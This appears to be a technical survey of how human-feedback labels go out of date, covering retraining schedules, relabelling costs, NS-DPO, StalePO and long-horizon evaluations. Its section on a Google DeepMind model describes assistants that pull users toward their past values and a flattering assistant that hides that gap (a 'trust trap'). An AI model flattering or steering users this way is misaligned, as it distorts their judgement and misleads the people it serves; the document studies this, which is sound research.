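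Random assignment matters because people who choose to avoid AI may have different tastes from the start. Even then, the comparison can understate AI's influence, since non-users read text that assistants wrote and talk to people who use AI.

Regular retraining may not break the loop. Carroll and colleagues point out that once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he may ask for more of them each time the developer collects his preferences.

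### The Google DeepMind model

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned a loop of this kind into equations. Each simulated user has values V, written as a list of numbers, and a personal assistant with an estimate of them, M. The environment E is the set of values that would serve the user best at the time. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the user:

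M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

The user moves as well:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from the environment. M is an average of the user's earlier values, so the assistant pulls the user back towards those values.

The first equation determines how far the estimate falls behind. Suppose the user's values move at a steady speed v, and call the gap between the user and the estimate g. Each step adds v to the gap and removes λg:

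g(t+1) = g(t) + v − λg(t)

The gap g stops growing when the amount the model closes each year, λg, equals the amount opinion moves, v, so the gap settles at g = v/λ. If opinion moves 1.6 points a year, as US support for same-sex marriage did, a model that closed a fifth of the gap each year would end up 1.6 / 0.2 = 8 points behind, or five years out of date. If it closed half the gap each year, it would end up 3.2 points behind.

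This lag does not depend on α, but the user's distance from the environment does:

user's lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

The next table uses the paper's default values, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and assumes that the environment moves 0.002 in the same direction at every step.

| Assistant's pull (α) | User's lag behind the environment | Assistant's lag behind the environment | Gap between user and assistant |
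|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The user is six times as far behind with the strongest pull as with no pull, yet user and assistant agree equally well in every row. In the simulation, the chance that a user relies on the assistant is exp(−γ × gap²), where the gap is the one between them. With the default γ of 5, that chance is 99.8% in all three cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape by hiding part of the gap from the user.

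Tomašev and colleagues also tested sudden changes in the environment. After a very large change, users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Users with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed far from the new environment for the remaining 120 steps of the run and kept using their assistants. In other runs, recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

In the basic equations this is a delay, although the paper describes it as value lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of a single disturbance always die away, so users would catch up if the environment then stayed still. The lag can be permanent only if the environment keeps moving. With the default λ and w, the remaining distance eventually halves about every 14 steps without any pull, every 32 steps when α = 0.1 and every 89 steps when α = 0.5.

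In one extension, norms also follow the average user, so assistants that hold users back also slow the norms. If norms respond to users as quickly as users learn from norms, they move at half the speed that outside causes alone would produce. Adding assistants with α = λ reduces that fraction from half to a third. A developer who measured slow drift in such a society might wrongly conclude that the model had little to catch up with.

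The v/λ result depends only on steady drift and an estimate that closes a fixed share of the gap at each step. The finding that users are harmed depends on stronger assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift any increase in α makes the outcome worse, but they assume that the assistant pulls users only towards their own past and that the environment is moving in the right direction. An assistant that introduced users to new arguments would not fit the first assumption. On the second, the researchers acknowledge that their model does not distinguish helpful drift from harmful drift, such as an erosion of human rights, which attachment to older values might resist. The simulation's settings are illustrative and its steps have no fixed length in days, so it cannot predict how long real people would take to adapt.

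Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull and raising λ whenever the user is far from the environment, E. Developers can't observe E directly, so they would need a substitute. A panel of people who have not used the model would be better than agreement with users, which is unsuitable because it stays high in the trust trap.

### How quickly to follow

However, a model that updates quickly may follow noise, pressure or manipulation. Noise is the easiest of these to quantify. If each year's labels contain an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the model's estimate has a random error with standard deviation σ√(λ / (2 − λ)). The table below assumes σ is 3 points.

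| Share of the gap closed each year | Lag if opinion moves 1.6 points a year | Lag if opinion moves 0.2 points a year | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Slow updating is clearly worse when opinion moves quickly. When opinion moves slowly, closing 20% of the gap gives a typical total error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 points for closing all of it. A developer can make faster updating safer by buying more labels, which reduces random error but not errors that raters share.

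Slow updating protects only partly against manipulation, because it makes the initial error smaller but longer-lasting. Suppose an organised campaign shifts one year's labels by 20 points. A model that closes half the gap between itself and the current labels each year is off by 10 points at first, but by only 0.6 points in the fifth year. A model that closes a fifth of the gap is off by only 4 points at first, but still by 1.6 points in the fifth year. The total error over time is the same for both models.

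It is better to stop bad labels before they reach the model. A campaign can flood volunteered feedback more easily than a sample of randomly chosen raters. Requiring a change to appear in two rounds several months apart filters out many passing fashions and the effects of tired raters. Neither check removes influence that has already spread through the whole population. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updates could make a system oscillate, which is another reason to test an update before releasing it.

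Waiting also has drawbacks. If a model influences its users, keeping it unchanged may hold them to an older standard. But developers can update the model faster for some labels than for others, either through the retraining schedule or by discounting old labels in training. A confirmed drug interaction justifies replacing the affected labels within days. A change in what people find funny can wait for a second round of annotation. A change that appears only among the model's users should wait until people who have not used the model reach the same judgement.

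## Choosing what to relabel and training on labels of different ages

A developer who decides to follow a change in judgement still has to work out how often to pay for new labels, which items to relabel, and how to use the old labels that nobody has checked.

### How often to relabel

The timing is easiest to calculate when the standard moves steadily. Suppose the model's agreement with current raters falls by r points a month after each relabelling, and each lost point costs the developer c a month, for example in complaints and corrections. After t months the model is rt points behind, and staleness costs crt a month. Over an interval of T months that adds up to crT²/2. If each round of relabelling costs K, the average monthly cost is

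K/T + crT/2

Relabelling less often makes the first term smaller and the second one larger. The sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2K / (cr))

For K = $60,000, r = 0.5 and c = $4,000, T is √60, or about 7.7 months.

| Months between rounds | Relabelling cost per month | Staleness cost per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $15,000 | $4,000 | $19,000 |
| 7.7 | $7,750 | $7,750 | $15,500 |
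| 12 | $5,000 | $12,000 | $17,000 |
| 24 | $2,500 | $24,000 | $26,500 |

The total cost changes little near the minimum, so rough estimates are good enough. Relabelling once a year raises the total by about 10% compared with relabelling every 7.7 months. If the true r is half or double the developer's estimate, the total for the resulting schedule is only 6% higher than for the best one.

The formula assumes that relabelling restores all the lost agreement and that the model stays in use indefinitely. If the developer plans to replace the model after H months, one relabelling halfway through saves crH²/4. With these figures, the saving exceeds $60,000 only if H is more than about 11 months.

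K is easy to underestimate. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a relabelling of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image classifiers. The team wrote its guidelines in advance and trained its own annotators, but they kept finding edge cases. Midway through, the team had to revise class definitions, add attributes and send annotators back to images they had already labelled. A small pilot round can reveal some of these problems before the developer has spent most of the money.

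### When a trigger beats a calendar

Standards can also change in jumps. Suppose agreement falls by 6 points once a year, on an unpredictable date. The average rate is still half a point a month, but now each month of delay after the jump costs $24,000. If the developer relabels every 7.7 months, the average delay is 3.9 months, so staleness and relabelling each cost about $93,000 a year. A trigger that led to relabelling within a month of the jump would cost $24,000 in staleness and $60,000 in relabelling. The trigger would still be cheaper if monitoring and false alarms added up to $100,000 a year.

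A trigger is less useful when the standard moves slowly. In the steady example, the best time to relabel is when agreement has fallen by 3.9 points, but a single weekly sample of 300 labels would miss a fall of that size more than half the time.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared retraining on a calendar with retraining on a trigger in 3,933 runs on artificial and real data. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The calendar spaced them evenly. One trigger retrained the model whenever the recent error rate passed a limit, and another used ADWIN, a statistical test that compares older errors with newer ones. The table gives accuracy after the change on the artificial data, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

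| Kind of change | Calendar | Error trigger | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Alternating between two standards | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The triggers did badly because they used their budgets too early or left much of them unused. The error trigger used between 66% and 77% of its budget before anything had changed. Its limit was an error rate of 27% over 200 items. The normal rate was about 24%, and with so few items, chance alone often moves the rate by 3 points. ADWIN was not sensitive enough, and used only 30% of its budget when the change was gradual. The triggers led when the standard alternated, but the error trigger's advantage over the calendar was not statistically significant.

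Dasari also found that no retraining schedule was meaningfully better than never retraining if the model learned from every new label as it arrived. That result depends on using simple linear classifiers and getting free labels immediately after each prediction. Developers who need human judgements have to buy them and wait for them. But they know when a guideline or policy changes, and that is a better trigger than a noisy error rate. It therefore makes sense to relabel on a fixed schedule and add an extra round for the affected items after each change. Dasari suggests testing such combinations but did not try any.

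The whole process also has to fit within the interval between scheduled retrainings. In Dasari's simulations, when retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other scheduled retraining.

### Methods that take costs into account

Staleness matters only for questions that people ask. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, built this into an algorithm called CARA, which estimates the staleness of each user query from the model's errors on similar labelled items:

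staleness of a query = average over new labelled items of (similarity to the query × model's error on the item)

CARA subtracts the same quantity calculated on the model's training data, so a question that was always hard doesn't count as stale. One version retrains when the total for all queries passes a limit, another when the total accumulated since the last retraining passes one, and a third at fixed intervals. Each version uses the limit or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data.

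On Australian electricity prices, the version of CARA with a simple limit retrained 2.4 times on average, and its cost was within about 8% of the best schedule in hindsight. ADWIN retrained 20 times and was more accurate (72% compared with 68%), but its cost was 286% above the best. On flight delays, all three versions of CARA came within about 6% of the best schedule, so retraining on a well-chosen calendar did as well as retraining on a trigger.

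*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of models not yet trained, then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost of retraining and of waiting. This method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and another method, CARA, did slightly better on the other. In the main experiments, the forecasts used about seven earlier rounds of data and models. A developer who relabelled every 7.7 months would need more than four years to collect that many.

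Retraining less often does not always reduce accuracy. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) reports that periodic retraining predicted sales at least as well as continuous retraining. But sales, prices and flight delays are recorded anyway, so the cost considered in these studies is mostly computing. For human judgements, the labels may be the largest part of K, and the developer can reduce that part by relabelling fewer items.

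### Choosing the items

The best items to relabel first are those under a rule that has changed. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating posts that combine images and text, breaks platform policies into small rules and tags each case with the rules it activates. The benchmark tests how models reason about rules, but a developer could add the same kind of tag to old items whose raters never recorded which rule they applied. When a rule becomes broader, the developer also has to search old items by content, because the new rule may cover items that the old one did not.

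Items near the decision boundary are also good candidates for relabelling. If a reward model gives two responses almost the same score, a slight shift in people's standard can reverse the preference. Raters are least consistent on these items, so the developer needs several new labels for each one and a separate noise floor. The model's uncertainty is a poor guide after an abrupt rule change, though. A model trained to reject gory fiction may reject a scene with high confidence even though the new policy allows it.

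A random sample of everything else can catch changes that nobody expected. If a topic makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one item about it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). One changed label could easily be noise, but several on the same topic are a reason to relabel more of it.

Software can help find new topics. *When Rules Fall Short* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes short videos whose problems the existing rules miss, groups them, and drafts a policy for each group. People still have to review the drafts because the agent sometimes selects the wrong videos.

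### Correcting for a targeted sample

A developer who relabels 1,000 of 60,000 comparisons will find more outdated labels for the same money by targeting the ones most likely to be outdated than by choosing at random. But the share of outdated labels in that targeted sample will be higher than the share in the whole dataset.

| Group | Items in the dataset | Items relabelled | Labels that changed |
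|---|---|---|---|
| Under a changed rule | 900 | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| Near the boundary | 9,100 | 400 | 100 (25%) |
| Everything else | 50,000 | 300 | 12 (4%) |

In the sample, 292 labels changed, or 29.2%. As with the strata in a weekly sample, the developer has to weight each group's rate by the group's size:

(900 × 0.60 + 9,100 × 0.25 + 50,000 × 0.04) / 60,000 = 8.0%

The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 10%. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the last group, where each relabelled item represents 167 others. If the developer had skipped that group, no weighting could have corrected the estimate, because the sample would have included none of the group's 50,000 items. The 8.0% also includes ordinary inconsistency, which the developer still has to remove group by group.

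Based on the same figures, the rest of the budget is best spent on items under the changed rule, then on those near the boundary. Finding one changed label takes fewer than two relabelled items in the first group, four in the second and 25 elsewhere. At $1 per item, relabelling both groups costs $10,000, compared with $60,000 for the full set. If this restored nearly all the lost agreement, the best interval between rounds would fall from 7.7 months to 3.2. Small targeted rounds should therefore be more frequent than full ones.

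### Discarding, correcting or unlearning old labels

After a partial relabelling, most of the dataset still has its old labels. Discarding them all is simple but wasteful, since about 92% of the labels in the example would stay the same.

Sometimes a program can correct old labels without a rater. *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of annotated research papers on prion diseases, lists rules that changed during the project. At first, annotators did not label the word "brain", but under the final guidelines they mark it as an anatomical location. They also used to mark whole phrases such as "sensitivity of 61%", and now mark only the number. A script could make both changes throughout the old annotations.

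A new rule can't correct old labels if the record lacks the information it needs, as with the old Gleason totals of 7. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, mention heart failure, which doctors classify by the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The thresholds have changed, but a program can apply the new ones if the hospital stored the measurement itself. A rater should still check a random sample of the corrected labels.

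Correcting or deleting a label in the dataset does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain from scratch without those data. Porter and colleagues recommend this for small models, and for high-risk ones where it is practical. Approximate methods adjust the existing model, often within hours, but give weaker assurance that the data no longer affect it. A developer can also split the data in advance and train a separate component on each part, then retrain only the components that used the affected labels.

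Unlearning can remove too much or too little. Porter and colleagues warn that a skin-cancer model made to unlearn one group of patients may get worse for other patients with similar skin. They also cite a study of prostate scans in which simple fine-tuning preserved much of the model's performance on the data it was meant to unlearn.

Unlearning is at best half of the solution to judgement drift, because removing raters' old preference for refusing gory stories doesn't teach the model that they now prefer to see them written. Porter and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may first call for correction, masking or retraining on corrected data. Unlearning is more suitable when the data should have no influence at all, for example because a patient has withdrawn consent.

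### Giving older comparisons less weight

*Right Now, Wrong Then* proposes keeping old comparisons but reducing their influence. Its method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), starts from a reward r(x, a, t) that depends on the time t as well as the prompt x and response a. The aim is to train an assistant for the present time, T. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty, here of strength τ, keeps the assistant close to the starting model. The assistant that does best after this penalty gives response a with probability

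π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) × e^(r(x, a, T)/τ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, a, T) = τ log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z(x) terms cancel. If raters preferred a to b, the difference is

h = τ log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − τ log(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x))

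Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all comparisons. NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight that depends on when the rater made it:

loss = sum over comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log σ(h))

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of γ⁰ = 1. If each step is a month and γ = 0.95, the weights are as follows.

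| Months before the latest batch | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.54 |
| 24 | 0.29 |
| 48 | 0.09 |

In the earlier example, 77 of 100 raters chose a response in 2022 but only 40 of 100 did in 2026, and pooling the two batches gave a reward gap of 0.34. If the batches are 48 months apart, each 2022 choice has a weight of 0.085. The weighted share is then (0.085 × 77 + 40) / (8.5 + 100), or 43%, and the gap is −0.29, which is much closer to the −0.41 from the 2026 choices alone.

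Discounting loses useful information when judgements haven't changed. With γ = 0.95, 100 equal monthly batches are only about as informative as 39 unweighted ones. The weights depend on age alone, so a comparison of two arithmetic answers loses influence as quickly as a comparison of two jokes. A developer could avoid this by setting γ separately for each topic. Discounting also doesn't help on topics with no new labels. If every comparison on a topic dates from 2022, they all have the same reduced weight, and the model still learns the 2022 preference.

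The researchers tested NS-DPO on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Using survey questions on global issues, they gradually moved the preferred answers over 100 time steps from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked over 60% of test pairs in line with the final preferences, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt instead made no meaningful difference.

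In a test of sudden change with 10,000 comparisons, one reward model labelled those up to a certain step and another labelled the rest. When the change came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. For example, if the change comes at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons follow the new standard, but γ = 0.95 gives them about 65% of the total weight. NS-DPO and ordinary DPO did about equally well on this dataset when the two reward models disagreed on 70% or fewer of the labels, and also when there was no change.

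The researchers simulated all of this drift. The sudden changes reversed at least half of the labels, which might happen for one topic after a policy revision but is unlikely across a whole dataset. In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know. The results show that the method works when drift is very strong, but not that it would help with a change of 8%.

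### Comparisons made against an older model

Comparisons can also go out of date because the model has improved. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Amazon's translation service, where human editors had corrected the output of an older system. The new model's translations were already better than those corrections in most respects, but the corrections still had better style.

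DPO is a poor fit for such data. It makes the corrected translation more likely relative to the uncorrected one, but it may do so by making the new model produce more text like the old correction. StalePO learns from the difference between the two without treating the correction as a model answer. It combines three changes:

- It tends to make both old translations less likely, and the uncorrected one more so.
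- It adds a penalty if the new model's own original translation becomes less likely than before training.
- It limits changes to the probabilities of individual tokens (words or parts of words), so that fixing one phrase disturbs the rest less.

The penalty that protects the model's own translation y is

max(0, log(π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)))

If training halves the probability of y, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability stays the same or rises, the penalty is zero.

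Dhaipule and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 English–Hindi examples, chosen for their improvements in style and punctuation. An LLM judge then checked 5,000 new translations on seven criteria. The share that passed all seven rose by 14.9 percentage points with StalePO. It fell by 0.4 points with DPO and rose by 1.8 when the model simply imitated the corrections. None of StalePO's three parts raised the share by more than 0.6 points alone. Professional translators checked 2,000 translations and found a similar gain of 13.8 points.

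The improvement came with a drop in the pass rate for accuracy, of 5.4 points according to the LLM judge and 3.5 according to the translators. On English–Turkish, where the data were unfiltered and the model started out better, the overall gain was 4.6 points, and no translators checked it.

StalePO does not help if the new model is already better than the old corrections in every respect. If the corrections are better in every respect, imitating them is more appropriate. StalePO is also unsuitable for judgement drift, because it assumes people still prefer the corrected version to the uncorrected one. If readers had come to prefer the wording that editors used to remove, StalePO would keep training the model on the outdated preference.

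### Keeping the standard outside the model

A developer can avoid some retraining by storing the standard separately from the model's weights. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) notes that a policy change in a conventional moderation system typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training. It instead uses one model to describe a post in words and another to apply the policy to the description, so only the second model needs retraining when the policy changes. But the description may leave out a detail that matters only under the new policy.

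*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a system without retraining, in which a language model reads the written policy each time it judges a post. The developer changes the standard by editing the policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps the standard in a library of decided cases and adapts to new policies by updating the library. Cases can capture distinctions that are hard to write as rules, but they are human labels and can also go out of date.

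The ChronoEvo tests of revised guidelines showed that models do not reliably follow a standard they have been given. When a model's labels disagree with people's, *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends finding out why before editing the written rules. If the rule is clear and the model misapplied it, the wording is not the problem. If the rule is ambiguous, the developer can clarify it. If the rules lack the criterion that would decide the case, adding one changes the standard, and an expert needs to justify it. If people labelled similar items inconsistently, rewriting the rule to reproduce their labels would build the inconsistency into the policy.

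Many standards, such as what people find funny, are not written down. A reward model could infer the current standard from a few recent comparisons in its prompt. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple version of this approach can fail even with unlimited examples.

Their model averages the choices in the examples and converts the average into a reward by a fixed linear rule. Suppose two responses differ only in length, and the model was trained on people whose reward for the shorter one is higher by 1, so they choose it 73% of the time. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, their average is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so the model learns to multiply averages by about 2.16. A new group has a much stronger preference, with a reward gap of 4, and chooses the shorter response 98% of the time. Their average is 0.96, which the model converts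 into a gap of only 2.1. It therefore predicts they will choose the shorter response 89% of the time, and more examples will not correct the error.

Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to recover the strength of a preference, and propose adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. They report improvements on artificial data and on real human decisions. But their proof covers only a transformer with a single simplified layer. Ordinary logistic regression can recover the strength of a preference from enough choices, so the limitation comes from the model's design, not the choices. Response times also depend on how tired the rater is and how long the responses are.

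### Checks after retraining

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, so many developers first release it to a small share of users and compare the two. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure that puts every retrained model through a two-stage trial of this kind and restores the old model if the new one does badly. If there are too few labels to retrain safely, the procedure alerts a person instead.

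The trial was often not worth running. When one retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the net result on 11 of 13 data streams. When a retraining counted for more, the full procedure beat all three alternatives (retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and never retraining) on four streams, each within a limited range of weights. On one dataset of forest types, for example, a retraining had to count as much as 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions. In a test with subtly corrupted data, the procedure restored an old model about nine times per run but still did worse than retraining at every alarm.

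These tests counted all errors equally, but some errors, such as dangerous medical advice, are far worse than others. A $60,000 relabelling round also costs far more than one ordinary error. Both facts make a trial easier to justify for a chat assistant than for most of these data streams.

Before a trial, the developer can compare the old and new models on relabelled test items. The new model should agree with current raters more often than the old one where the standard has changed, and about as often elsewhere. Porter and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a loss is acceptable and checking vulnerable groups of patients separately.

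Suppose the developer will accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points on unchanged items. On 1,000 of them, the old model matches raters on 950 and the new one on 942, because the new model corrects 20 of the old model's errors and makes 28 new ones. The loss is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.2. Although the loss is not statistically significant, the new model has not passed, because a loss of more than 2 points is plausible. The developer needs more test items to decide.

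Restoring the old model is not always safe. If the developer retrained because of a newly discovered drug interaction, the old model will recommend the dangerous combination again. Before the new model goes live, the developer should prepare and test a temporary safeguard, such as a warning in the prompt or a block on answers about that combination.

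## What a long-horizon evaluation would have to show

Regular re-annotation is worth its cost only if models trained on human feedback become outdated. A long-horizon evaluation would have to show that a model trained on feedback from one date agrees less with comparable people at later dates, that the drop is larger than the noise floor, and that it happens because people's standards have changed.

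Each existing study lacks part of what a long-horizon evaluation would need. The kidney choices in *Moral Change or Noise?* spanned about two weeks, and the Duke researchers' ratings of ideas were about three weeks apart. The ICLR reviews span eight years but cover different papers each year. Netflix's experiments with its LLM judge lasted only months.

### What to keep, repeat and record

| What the study needs | Rival explanation it helps to rule out |
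|---|---|
| Archived model versions, with their settings and saved responses | Someone changed the model |
| Anchor items, judged twice within weeks and then at regular intervals | Users' questions changed, or raters are merely inconsistent |
| Overlapping panels, with some new raters in each round | New raters are stricter or more lenient |
| Dated instructions, with the old version reused for part of each round | The wording or layout changed |
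| Raters' reasons, and what information they had | Raters were tired, or learned a new fact |
| A group with little exposure to the model | The model influenced its own raters |

Suppose an archived model's answers match raters on 84% of the anchor items at the start, 83% when the same raters repeat the task two weeks later, and 77% three years later. Ordinary inconsistency changes which items match but should hardly change the overall match rate, and the two-week repeat checks this. The anchor items must stay out of the model's training data. Otherwise the model will have learned some of the raters' one-off mistakes from the first round, and it will agree less with any second round, even one held the next day.

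Zhang and Esposito show that researchers can put scores from different batches on one scale even if no rater serves in every round, as long as overlapping raters link the batches in an unbroken chain, for example raters A and B in one year, B and C in the next, and C and D in the year after. But their method assumes that raters' severity stays constant, and a study of judgement drift has to measure changes in severity, so the panels also need anchor items.

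### A backtest with existing labels

A developer with several years of dated labels can run a backtest now. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, train a model on the data up to each cutoff and test it on every period, before and after the cutoff. They hold back 30% of each period's data for testing, so no model sees its test items in training.

The invented figures below show how often a reward model picks the response that raters preferred. Each model learns from the 50,000 most recent comparisons at the end of a year, all of them from that year. (Holzinger and Colletti use all past data, which gives later models more examples as well as newer ones.)

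| Trained on labels up to | Tested on 2023 labels | Tested on 2024 labels | Tested on 2025 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| 2024 | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| 2025 | 74% | 77% | 79% |

The 2023 model's score drops 7 points across its row, but the later comparisons may be harder. The last column avoids this problem because every model in it is tested on the same items and labels. There the 2023 model scores 6 points lower than the 2025 model, so its age accounts for most of the drop.

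Those 6 points still combine the effects of newer labels and newer items, since the 2025 model learned from both. To separate the effects, the developer has current raters relabel the 2023 training items and trains another model on the result. If that model scores 75% on the 2025 test, the labels account for 2 of the 6 points and the items for the other 4. Re-annotation would then recover 2 points, while recovering the rest would require collecting comparisons on newer items.

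A gap of 2 points is hard to measure. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the test comparisons, the developer needs about 2,000 comparisons to detect the gap 80% of the time. Rater noise also makes the gap look smaller. When raters depart from their usual answer 10% of the time, a true gap of 2.5 points appears as 2. Some of the 2 points may also come from annotation drift, unless some of the 2023 raters help with the relabelling.

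### How changing inputs imitate staleness

Input drift alone can make all the old feedback look outdated. Suppose a model trained in 2023 is right on 85% of questions about established topics and 65% of questions about new ones. If new topics grow from 10% to 40% of questions by 2025, its score falls from 83% to 77%. A retrained model that is right on 85% of both would score 8 points higher.

Holzinger and Colletti trained models to identify the sex of American high-school seniors in 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013, and accuracy fell as the gap between training and test years grew. A person who relabelled a 1920 portrait today would almost always choose the same label, so changes in hair and clothing can explain the fall, but a changed labelling standard can't. Models that relied on small, distinctive details were the most accurate at first and lost accuracy fastest. Because the type of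 model affects the speed of the decline, a backtest should use the same type in every row.

Other backtests have the same ambiguity. In *ParsHate* (2026), a hate-speech classifier trained on Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had a macro-F1 score above 88 on tweets from 2020–2022, but only in the mid-50s to mid-60s on tweets from 2013–2015. (Macro-F1 gives hateful and other tweets equal weight.) The years are when the tweets were written, so the scores do not show whether people in 2013 would have labelled them differently. In *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a model trained on data from before 2022 kept about 87% to 90% of its initial performance after one year and 63% to 73% after three. New items, new tastes or both could have caused the decline.

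### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous language models. They vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

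The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Choices between the two answers were much steadier. During 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend (95% confidence interval for the change, −1.9 to 1.9 points).

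Individual voters became harsher over time. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, so a changing pool of voters cannot explain the whole rise. First-time voters were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, labels such as "acceptable" go out of date much faster than choices between two responses, and reward models are trained mostly on choices. That would help developers, but the evidence is indirect. The stronger model's share is an average over many prompts, so reversals in opposite directions could cancel out. It also fell by up to 9.4 points in 2023, when there were few votes.

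The main weakness is that voters brought new prompts each time. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), English fell from over 80% of Arena prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, difficulty and conversation length and still found a rise of 1.57 points a month. But the voting log contains no text, so they could not compare votes on identical prompts. The log also identifies voters by network address, which several people may share.

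The cause is uncertain too. Better models may have raised people's expectations, but the average quality of the models on Arena rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. The votes also can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models seemed to get worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When the researchers estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average decline fell to 0.19 points. They recommend using saved prompts and answers as a stricter anchor, and asking raters both which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. A multi-year study that followed both recommendations could test whether preference and acceptability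 labels age at different speeds.

### The same raters after 22 months

For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses in late 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used those ratings to fine-tune a small Llama model. In September 2025, 530 of the original raters compared four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the first response from the model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings in 28.5% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the original Llama model.

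Feedback that was 22 months old therefore still improved a model, as judged by the people who gave it. But much of the advantage came from longer responses, and the experiment had no model trained on 2025 feedback, so it can't show how much value the old ratings had lost. Adding such a model would test this directly.

The raters also reread their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, but 46.8% edited them when invited to. People may endorse an old statement partly because it is their own, so it would be better to have them write a new description before they see the old one.

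A study that starts now also can't count on finding many people with little exposure to language models for a comparison group several years later. In PRISM-X, the share of these raters who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%, or from about 103 people to 11. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks and then rate the same saved answers, with a delayed follow-up to see whether the effect lasts.

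### Asking again after people have used an answer

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that collects later judgements along with the reasons for them.

1. When someone discusses a topic such as travel or shopping with a chatbot, BITE asks for ratings of the response on qualities such as trust and relevance.
2. It then looks for an email on the same topic whose wording overlaps with the conversation, such as a hotel booking.
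3. When the user opens one, BITE displays the old response and asks for new ratings.
4. It also asks permission to share the browsing history between the two events, which can help to explain a change.

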